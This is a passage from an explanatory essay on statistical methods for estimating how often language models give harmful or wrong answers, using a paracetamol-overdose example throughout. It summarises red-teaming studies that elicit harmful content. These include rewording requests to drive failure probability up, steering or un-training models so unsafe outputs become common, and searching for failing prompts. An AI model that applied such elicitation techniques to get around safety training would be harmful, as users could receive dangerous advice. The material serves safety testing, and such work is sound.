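Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. With one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing shrink to 16 months. A language model partly fits, since the servers that answer the public could generate 3 million test answers quickly. But somebody has to decide whether each answer is right, and they warn that this often takes longer than running the program. A pharmacist who spent one minute checking each of the 3 million answers would need 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work.

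Whether testing is feasible therefore depends heavily on how low a failure rate it must show. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that testers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. To show a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 answers, a tester needs 30,000 answers without a failure, which a pharmacist could grade in 500 hours. That is expensive but possible. The impossibility results apply to advice only if we hold it to something like the standard for flight controls.

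### What a clean record promises

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system with a clean record is likely to stay clean. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the tester describes a prior belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution and then updates it with the results. Suppose the tester begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After a failure-free period of length $t_0$, the probability of a further failure-free period of length *t* is

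$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

If the two periods are equally long, this is one half. Counting answers instead of hours gives nearly the same result, so after 3 million clean answers there is an even chance that the next 3 million will contain a failure. A model that gives a billion answers a day produces 3 million in just over four minutes. Its chance of getting through the whole day without a failure is about 0.3%.

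Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, because people who build a system usually have some grounds for an opinion about it. So they also worked backwards from a conclusion to what someone must have believed before the test. Suppose a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and someone concludes that it has an even chance of surviving another million. In one of their examples, that person already gave the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test, which added about four percentage points. They conclude that a modest test can lead to very high confidence only in someone who was already confident.

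This is a little too strong. The test added so little in their example because the person was already 92% sure that the system would pass it. By the same formula, someone who gave it only an even chance of passing could start from 25% and still arrive at 50%. The more we doubted that a system would pass a test, the more we learn when it does. But few people would doubt that a current model can answer a hundred ordinary questions about paracetamol, so we learn little when it does.

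Someone who wants a neutral prior still has to choose among several. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no events have occurred. After 3,000 clean answers, the expected failure rate is about one in 3,000 under the flat prior and one in 6,000 under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for representing a lack of prior knowledge.

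It also warns that using the 95% bound out of caution can lead to a worse decision. Suppose an old model has failed 15 of 30,000 tests, and a new one has passed all of its 3,000. The old model's upper bound is 0.077% and the new model's is 0.1%, so a hospital that compares the bounds will keep the old model. But with a flat prior, the expected failure rates are 0.053% for the old model and 0.033% for the new one, so the cautious choice is expected to harm more patients. The bound shows which failure rates the test has ruled out, but someone choosing between two systems also needs a best estimate.

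### A hundred tries of thirty prompts

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. But testers often save effort by running a few prompts many times each, and answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

Take 3,000 clean answers from 30 randomly drawn prompts with 100 tries each. If the model always fails on some prompts and never fails on the rest, the extra 99 tries add nothing. The tester really has 30 cases, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. If two tries of the same prompt are no more alike than tries of different prompts, all 3,000 count. For situations in between, survey statisticians divide the number of answers by

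$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where *m* is the number of tries per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between two tries of the same prompt. A correlation of only 0.1 makes the 3,000 answers worth about 275, which raises the bound to 1.1%.

A test with no failures can't be used to estimate $\rho$, because all the results are the same. The safe bound is 3 divided by the number of prompts, ignoring repeats. This bound holds however the failures are spread across prompts, but it requires the prompts to be independent draws, which rules out counting thirty rewordings of one question as thirty prompts.

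Broadwater tested four models at temperature zero with 90 prompts from 18 categories of risk, including fraud and weapons. A conventional short test gave each prompt three tries. A longer one gave each prompt 100 tries, for 9,000 answers per model. The open model Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 on the short test but failed 19.5% of the time on the long one. GPT-OSS-20B, also open, scored 0.989 on the short test and failed 7.8% of the time on the long one.

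This comparison is less clear evidence that short tests understate risk than Broadwater takes it to be. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since the short test gave half marks to answers that did not clearly refuse a harmful request, while the long test counted them as failures. With half marks, Gemma's long-test score would still be only about 0.88. More tries make an average steadier but don't lower it, so something besides the number of tries probably differed between the two runs.

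More tries do reveal prompts that fail only occasionally. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower on the long test. Broadwater also found that the estimates settled after roughly 20 to 50 tries per prompt. After that, a tester would usually learn more from a new prompt than from another try. If none of the 9,000 answers had failed, the safe bound would have been 3/90, or 3.3%.

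The failure rate also depended heavily on what counted as a failure. When Broadwater counted only harmful answers, Gemma's rate fell from 19.5% to 5.4% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 7.8% to 1.3%. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to take eight grams of paracetamol.

### Failures the grader misses

If a grader catches only 80% of failures, the tester sees them at a rate of 0.8*p* instead of *p*. A clean result then limits 0.8*p* to $3/n$, so *p* itself could be as high as

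$$\frac{3}{0.8\,n} = \frac{3.75}{n}.$$

For 3,000 tests the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. This is a small price, but the formula assumes that the grader has the same 80% chance of catching every failure, so it does not cover a kind that the grader always overlooks. (False alarms are easier to deal with, because a pharmacist can recheck the few answers that the grader flags.)

The tester also has to test the grader, again with a finite sample. If the grader catches 80 of 100 known failures, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its true catch rate runs from 71% to 87%.

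More commonly, people check a random sample of the grader's verdicts. In Broadwater's study, the language model GPT-4o mini graded 72,620 answers, and a manual review covered 100 of them. Even if the reviewer agreed with all 100 verdicts, by the rule of $3/n$ up to 3% of the grader's verdicts could be wrong, and all of those could be failures that it passed. A check of that size cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below 3%, however many answers the grader reads. To claim a rate below 0.1%, people would have to check about 3,000 verdicts themselves, which is as many answers as they would have read without the grader.

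Conventional software testing had reached a similar point by 2011, when Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* revisited their paper from twenty years earlier. Faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. As the number of tests stops being the main limit, they write, it matters more whether testers can trust the testing equipment and the "oracle", their term for whatever decides that an output is correct. They also write that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, and they object to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

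### Deciding when to stop

Suppose a tester wants to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and one of the first 3,000 answers is a failure. The upper bound on the rate is now 0.16%. It would fall back to 0.1% if the next 1,750 answers contained no failures, so the tester continues. If another failure appears, the tester can extend the test again.

Each extension gives a bad model another chance to pass. If the true failure rate is exactly 0.1%, the model has a 5% chance of passing the original test, 7.6% if the tester allows one extension, and 9.4% with two. In theory, a tester who kept extending the test would always pass the model eventually. Running separate batches and reporting the best one is worse. After 14 batches of 3,000, there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one had no failures.

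The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance. A tester who wants the option of extending the test can split the 5% risk between the two chances to pass. The model then passes if its first 3,700 answers contain no failures, or if its first 5,600 contain at most one.

In Bayesian methods, the updated belief depends only on the prior and the data, so the tester's reason for stopping does not change it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes software that uses this to save computing time. The software repeatedly calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability given the prior and the data. By default, it stops when the 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide. It also stops when further answers barely narrow the interval.

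Pilditch tried this in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten tries per question. The method would have cut the number of tries by 57% to 97%, and its score differed from the score from all the tries by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is therefore very useful for finding out whether a model scores roughly 50% or 80%.

The software is much less suitable for showing that failures are rare. It can stop testing when the interval runs from 95% to just under 100% correct, although the lower end means one failure in 20 answers. In simulations with moderate differences between questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The software takes extra care with rare events only when a model succeeds on less than 1% of tries, because Pilditch is concerned about missing a rare ability. Pilditch regards rare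 failures as less important to the decision when a model clearly can do a task, but they are the main concern when people rely on a model for advice about doses.

A tester could swap the labels and count each failure as a "success", which would switch on the extra care. But the software also restricts each question's estimated success rate to between 0.25% and 99.75%, for numerical stability. With either labelling, its estimate of the failure rate cannot fall below one in 400, even after 3 million answers without a failure.

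## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

If a model gives 3,000 answers without a failure, the $3/n$ rule puts its failure rate below about 0.1%, but a tester cannot tell from those results whether the rate is one in 5,000 or one in a billion. To narrow the range without a far larger test, the tester has to record more about each answer than whether it failed.

It helps to record how close the model came to failing. In the toy example at temperature 1, the model usually writes "4", which counts as a pass, but the probabilities show that the next token had a 1.9% chance of being "8". In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such near misses to forecast what will go wrong among far more prompts than anyone has tested.

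### Extending a line beyond the test

The method starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces a given behaviour when the model answers it once. The average of these probabilities over a prompt distribution is the failure rate. If *n* people each send one prompt, and prompt *i* has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that at least one of them gets a failure is

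$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

A few unusually bad prompts often account for much of this risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt will be:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each one into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share *S* of the test prompts scored at least that high. Among 1,000 prompts, that is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
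4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to the share $1/n$, read off the score there, and convert it back with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$. The result is the forecast for the worst of *n* prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of *S* falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern, but it is still an assumption that has to be checked against data.

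Suppose a tester measures how likely a model is to recommend an overdose in response to each of 1,000 questions about paracetamol. The worst question has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing such an answer, and the tenth-worst has a one-in-10,000 chance. Asking each question once would most likely produce no failures. A line through these two points (two instead of ten, to keep the arithmetic short) gives the following forecasts.

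| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

A test with no failures can still lead to a forecast that, among a million questions, there will be one that gets the model to recommend an overdose about once every eighteen times it is asked.

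To test such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

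A factor of ten either way is a wide margin, though much narrower than the range a clean test leaves open. A bigger reservation is that most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular sentence, because it can be calculated from a model's token probabilities without any sampling. That is like measuring the chance of "The daily maximum is 8 grams" and ignoring every other way to recommend an overdose. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but this experiment covered prompts that failed often enough for a few hundred samples to reveal a failure.

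The longest forecasts in these experiments covered a factor of about a thousand. Jones and colleagues expect the method to reach billions of prompts with "only slightly more extrapolation". But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million, which is about twice as far on the line's logarithmic scale as their longest forecasts.

### A kind of prompt missing from the test

The method has done worse on real prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with a chatbot. The researchers forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven open models tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low by a factor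 of 5 to 246, depending on the model, at the deployment size where that model's forecasts were least accurate. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

They split the error of a forecast into parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G.$$

*T* is noise from random sampling. It tends to push the forecast up, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts were too low only a third of the time. *C* appears when the scores depart from a straight line, and it can be positive or negative. *G* appears when the prompts in actual use include a rare and dangerous kind that the test lacks, and it can only make the forecast too low.

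Prompts from people with liver disease, which make up one in 5,000, could be of this kind. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably include none of them, while a million prompts in use will include about 200. If the model gives half of those 200 people a dangerous dose, the true figure for the worst prompt in a million is 50%, rather than the 5.4% forecast in the table above. Fitting a better curve to the same data would not correct the forecast, because the data come from people with healthy livers.

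Schwarzer and Niekum derived this effect mathematically and produced it in test sets they built to contain a rare kind of prompt. They did not isolate it on the toxic prompts, where the errors may be partly due to the tiny tests. When they tried one small model with a similar score and larger tests, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were again too low on average, but those from 5,000 were slightly too high and those from 25,000 clearly too high. It is safest to assume that the error can be large and that nobody can tell its direction from the test alone.

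Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small part and a large part, use the small part to forecast the worst scores in the large one, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error. Without a safeguard, this can make the forecast accurate by making the model worse. In one run without it, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of the model leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main version therefore blocks any adjustment that reduces the error by raising a risk score.

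With that safeguard, training cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password task and 14-fold for an agent crossing a grid with traps. For the toxic prompts, the first training runs broke the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler variant kept the models working and cut the squared error about threefold. All these results are for the kinds of prompts used in training, so a developer would still need a training set large and varied enough to include the people with liver disease.

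### Making failures common, then correcting for it

To extrapolate, the tester needs an elicitation probability for every test prompt. If that probability is one in 10,000, measuring it by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to the prompt. Importance sampling, a long-established technique for rare events, takes far fewer. The tester alters the model so that it fails often, samples answers from the altered version, and then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

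In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the general problem and tried this technique on very small models. They altered the prompts instead of the model, and estimated how often a random string of tokens would make the model rank a chosen token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random strings to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by methods that extrapolated from the numbers inside the model, and then by ordinary sampling.

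Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to measure how often a fixed prompt produces a harmful answer. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives the answer *y*, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the altered one does. Software can compute both by multiplying token probabilities. The tester samples *k* answers from the altered model and calculates

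$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the grader counts the answer as a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio $P/Q$ is the answer's weight. An answer that the alteration made a thousand times as likely counts for a thousandth of a failure.

For example, suppose a model can recommend an overdose of paracetamol in two ways, and a tester samples 1,000 answers from an altered version. On average, the counts would be these:

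| Answer | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight | Times seen | Weight × times seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eight grams a day" | 0.00004 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 200 | 0.04 |
| "Two tablets every hour" | 0.00006 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 30 | 0.06 |

The last column adds up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 answers. That is exactly the original model's rate (0.00004 plus 0.00006). A tester who sampled 1,000 answers from the original model would have a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

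Angell and colleagues alter a model by running it on harmful and harmless example texts, averaging its internal numbers for each group, and adding a multiple of the difference between the two averages as the model writes. If the altered model differs too much from the original, the weights become erratic, so they also blend the two models or switch to the original after the first few tokens.

They first showed how much ordinary tests can miss. They gave five open models 313 requests for harmful content, with no tricks to get around the models' training, and compared a single response, generated by always taking the most likely token, with 10,000 sampled responses.

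| Model | Prompts with a harmful answer on one try | Prompts with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, that is an increase from 5 prompts to about 232. Grader errors may account for some of the rise. With 10,000 tries per prompt, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of prompts. The grader used in the study flagged only 17.9% of prompts for Olmo, so its false alarm rate must be lower than one in 10,000 on at least that model's answers. All five models are also small and much less capable than current models.

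Importance sampling matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, while 500 answers sampled directly would have only a 5% chance of including a failure. It also did at least as well as direct sampling on harmless but leading questions, where the failures were flattery and invented facts, which are closer to the failures that matter for advice. The comparison on harmful requests left out prompts for which 10,000 direct samples contained no failure, since there was nothing to compare with. Some of the estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, are far too low to check by direct sampling.

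A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the next. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, the estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Estimates for many prompts can be used to make a forecast, as in the previous method, and Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded prompts to predict the worst of the other 70% fairly accurately. That was an easy case, because rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups and the second group was only a little over twice as large.

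### When the altered model fails differently

The formula is correct on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the model in the paracetamol example also fails in a third way, which the alteration makes rarer. The original model tells heavy drinkers that the full four grams is safe in one answer in 1,000, and the altered version does so in only one in 100,000. The true failure rate is now 0.0011. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered version has a 99% chance of missing the new failure, which leaves the estimate near 0.0001, about one-eleventh of the true rate. If the failure appears once, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 0.1, roughly ninety times the true rate.

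Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) encountered this problem with computer code in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They took a model that had been given extra training to write secure code, and reversed the effect of that training until insecure code became common. Reweighting worked well on short expressions, where each failure took a single form, but its estimates for longer programs were sometimes wrong by orders of magnitude. In one case none of the original model's insecure programs appeared among the altered model's failures, and the reweighted estimate was 77 times too low.

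Their own method uses the same altered answers differently. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the alteration and $P(\alpha)$ the failure rate at that strength. They measure the failure rate at one strength, $\alpha^*$, and the slope *s* at which its logarithm is rising there, and follow a straight line back to the strength $\beta$ of the model they care about:

$$\ln P(\beta) \approx \ln P(\alpha^*) + (\beta - \alpha^*)\,s.$$

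A single batch of answers is enough to find the slope, because the slope equals the average rate at which the log-probability of each sampled failure changes with $\alpha$. In the case where reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low, this method's estimate was 31% too high. With about 1,000 graded answers per batch, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the failure rates found by direct counting, which went down to a few in 100,000.

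The line can also give wrong estimates, and in the worst case its figure was eight times too low. Reichherzer and colleagues could explain which estimates went wrong by checking how many of the original model's failures also occurred in the altered one. Someone who needs the estimate cannot make that check, because it requires the large direct sample that the method is supposed to replace.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

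Angell and colleagues need the model's weights, and Reichherzer and colleagues need the full token probabilities of two versions of it. Outside testers of ChatGPT or Claude have neither. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, offer a method that needs only prompts and answers. It breaks a rare event *F* into a series of milder events, each containing the next:

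$$P(F) = P(F_1)\times P(F_2 \mid F_1)\times \cdots \times P(F \mid F_{m-1}).$$

Suppose *F* is an absurdly long answer. The tester draws 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. The tester then makes small random changes to these 100 to produce new prompts, and accepts only those whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of the 100. The rule for making the changes preserves the relative probabilities of the prompts. The shortest answer in the longest tenth of the new answers sets the next threshold. If 30% of the answers reach the target length after three rounds, the estimated probability of *F* is $0.1^3 \times 0.3 = 0.0003$.

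Eshra and colleagues measured excessive length and repetition in ten open models, and excessive length in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. They generated the prompts by turning random numbers into tokens. This allows an exact calculation, but the prompts are unlike anything people type, so they warn against reading their results as rates in actual use.

The method also requires failures that vary in severity. A tester could rank answers about paracetamol by the recommended dose and work upwards from four grams. But a model that confuses units may jump from "500 mg" to "500 g", leaving the tester no intermediate doses to work through.

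Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied the same stepwise idea to the numbers inside small models, using Wu and Hilton's problem. Importance sampling had often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs because its search never found a prompt that produced them. The way errors were scored determined whether the new method beat an older one that extrapolates from internal numbers. The older method tends to overestimate, so it could score better when underestimates were penalized heavily. Someone estimating how often a model recommends an overdose might reasonably prefer the older method for that reason.

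### Adding up the bad branches

None of these estimates comes with a guarantee. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a guaranteed lower bound on a prompt's failure probability. They use the tree of possible answers, in which every branch has an exact probability.

Their program starts at the root of the tree and repeatedly extends the branch that looks most promising. The ranking depends on the branch's probability and on how closely the model's internal numbers resemble those for harmful answers. When the grader flags a branch, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring it. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of failing branches found so far and *p* is the prompt's true failure probability, then

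$$\sum_{y \in \mathcal{F}} P(y) \le p.$$

The ranking is guesswork. A bad guess wastes time, but it can't make the total too high, because the program adds each branch's own probability and counts each branch only once.

At temperature 1, the toy model gives "8" a probability of 1.9% as the next token after "The daily maximum, in grams, is". If 10% of its answers begin with those words, this branch has a probability of 0.19%. If the standard counts any answer giving a maximum above four grams as a failure, whatever follows, then at least one answer in about 500 is a failure, and we can know this without examining the rest of the tree.

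Nazeri and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous information, mostly with a list of forbidden words as the grader and a budget of 1,000 tokens. At temperature 1, and with only the ten most likely tokens allowed at each step, the lower bound on the probability of failure was about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ for one request to Llama 3.2 3B and $2 \times 10^{-14}$ for a similar one to Phi-4. If each request were sent a billion times a day, the Llama model would fail at least 425 times a day on average, and Phi-4 at least once every 120 years. Cutting off unlikely tokens therefore did not remove the failures.

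Ordinary sampling with the same 1,000-token budget produced no failures, so its lower bound was zero. This baseline is easy to beat, because 1,000 tokens are enough for very few complete answers. The reported upper bounds imply about 12 answers from Phi-4 and 69 from the Llama model.

The method cannot show that a prompt is safe, because the lower bound is zero if the program finds no failing branch. Subtracting the total probability of known harmless answers from one gives an upper bound on *p*, but this bound is too weak to be useful for answers of typical length. A failure can be identified after a few tokens, when the branch still has a fairly high probability, whereas the tester must usually follow a harmless answer to its end. At one bit per token, a typical answer of 200 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. Checking a billion of them would lower the upper bound from 1 to about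 $1 - 10^{-51}$.

For long answers, a useful upper bound therefore has to come from sampling. In the Llama example it was 5.2%, so the true probability could be anywhere between 0.00004% and 5.2%. With very short answers, though, a tester can sometimes calculate the probability exactly. If a system lets the model reply only with a whole number of grams, and each number is a single token, the tester can read the probability of every possible reply and add up those that would be an overdose for that prompt.

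### Finding failures without knowing how common they are

Developers often have the more practical aim of finding and fixing as many failures as possible. Search-based testing looks for failures by treating the choice of prompts as an optimisation problem. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes each prompt by a set of features, such as its topic, politeness and spelling mistakes. A language model writes a prompt for each combination of features, and a grader scores the answers. The program then creates new combinations by mixing and altering the features of the prompts that produced the worst answers.

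The team, most of whom work at BMW, tried this on safety questions and on assistants that recommend places to drivers. For the assistants, 13 features gave more than 11 million combinations, and each run tested about 1,000 of them. Overall, the search found an average of 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods, and up to 4.3 times.

Suppose a search like this tries 1,000 questions about paracetamol, and 300 of them lead the model to recommend a dangerous dose. The developer can learn from those 300 examples but can't infer that 30% of users are in danger, because the program deliberately steered towards questions that fail. Such questions could make up a tenth of what people ask, or they could be so contrived that nobody will ever ask one. Jones and colleagues make this point about optimising for failures in general, and add that a search can also miss failures that matter by looking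 in the wrong place.

Testers can sometimes use the results of a search for failures to estimate the failure rate. Wu and Hilton note that any method of finding failures becomes a form of importance sampling if the tester can calculate the weights. For a search over prompts, this requires knowing how likely the search was to produce each prompt and how likely a user is to send it. The second probability is harder to get, because nobody has a formula for how likely a person with a headache is to type a particular question.

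An unsuccessful search is hard to interpret too. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the result as random. A tester therefore can't infer how often a failure happens from how hard it is to find. If a search tries 1,000 prompts and finds no failure, the tester can't claim the $3/n$ bound, because the prompts were not drawn at random from the ones people send.

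## Which errors are random and which are systematic

Even a user who knew a model's exact failure rate would not know whether it is worth asking again. If a model gets a dose wrong once in fifty answers, another try might correct the mistake or repeat it.

A rare error is not necessarily random, and may still be there on the next try. An error's rarity depends on how many prompts can trigger it and how often it recurs when someone repeats one of those prompts. These two factors can combine in four ways.

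| | Recurs on nearly every try | Appears on a few tries |
|---|---|---|
| Few prompts trigger it | Too high a dose for people who mention liver disease | Grams instead of milligrams in one answer in 100, but only in answers about syrup for infants |
| Many prompts trigger it | No warning that cold remedies may contain paracetamol | "8 grams" in one answer in 50 to any question about the daily limit |

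An error that recurs is systematic, even if hardly anyone ever sends a prompt that triggers it.

Systematic errors can be narrow or widespread. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that many models made mistakes when comparing negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91° east, which few people ask a chatbot to do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models chose "contradiction" far too often. It was the right answer for only 16.5% of the 1,000 items, but wrongly choosing it accounted for 51% of the mistakes on the items all nine models got wrong.

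### Two models that are wrong 2% of the time

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. Model R, whose errors are random, has a 2% chance of getting a question wrong each time it is asked. Model S, whose errors are systematic, always gets the same 20 questions wrong and the other 980 right. If a tester asks each question once, Model S makes 20 errors and Model R makes about 20, usually between 12 and 28, so the tester can't tell from the scores which model's errors are random.

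Now suppose the tester asks each question three times and takes the majority answer. Model R gives a wrong majority only if at least two of its three tries are wrong, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.02^2 \times 0.98 + 0.02^3 \approx 0.0012,$$

or 0.12%. Model S is still wrong 2% of the time, and would be after three hundred tries.

The tester can tell the two apart cheaply by repeating only the questions that failed. All 20 of Model S's failures will recur. Each of Model R's has a 2% chance of recurring, so most likely none will. (In the earlier formula for repeated tries, the correlation $\rho$ is 0 for Model R and 1 for Model S.)

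The difference also affects whether a user can spot an error. Someone who asks Model R the same question every day will get a wrong answer about once every fifty days, and it will look odd next to the other forty-nine. Model S gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked one of its 20 bad questions, so a user who repeats the question has no reason to suspect the answer.

Most real models lie somewhere between these extremes, with a different chance of error on each question. If a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, taking the majority of three answers lowers a 30% chance of error to 22% but raises a 60% chance to 65%. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not that answer is right.

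Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested majority voting with two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. A majority of 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet voting slightly improved average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. If a model gets a question right on one try in ten, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most ten percentage points, whereas voting raised accuracy on a few questions by more than sixty. These models got most of the questions wrong, which is about the worst case for voting. A model that is wrong 2% of the time has far fewer questions on which voting can do harm.

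Researchers have also turned consistency into a score. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) five times on each task. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, the score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2.$$

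A task contributes 1 to the score if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Model S would get a perfect score, and Model R would get about 0.94 with five runs per question. A high score therefore means that one run is a good guide to the next, but the agent may be failing consistently.

Rabanser's team tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Consistency remained low, even though they set the temperature to zero wherever they could. They also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

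### Splitting the error into bias and variance

For Models R and S, we know where the errors come from because we made them up. With a real model, researchers have to estimate it from repeated answers. Count a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. If the model is wrong with probability *p* on a question, its average score is *p*, and its expected squared error, which is also *p*, splits into two parts:

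$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Variance makes up 98% of Model R's error and none of Model S's.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied more general versions of this split that also consider which wrong answer the model gives. They collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 family. All of these models can "reason", meaning they write out intermediate steps before answering. The questions came from science and general-knowledge tests, programming tasks and AI safety tests.

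The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. But among answers to the same question, those with more reasoning than the median also had a clearly higher variance share than those with less, although their accuracy was about the same.

On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, that share tended to rise with model size, though the trend was noisy.

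When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. This is the same pattern as in the 2% example, but in real data. It suggests that asking again helps most with questions that take a lot of reasoning, such as how a dose should change for someone with three illnesses and five medicines. But even when variance makes up 80% of the error, the other 20% is bias, which could still hurt many people if the total error is high.

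### Switching reasoning on

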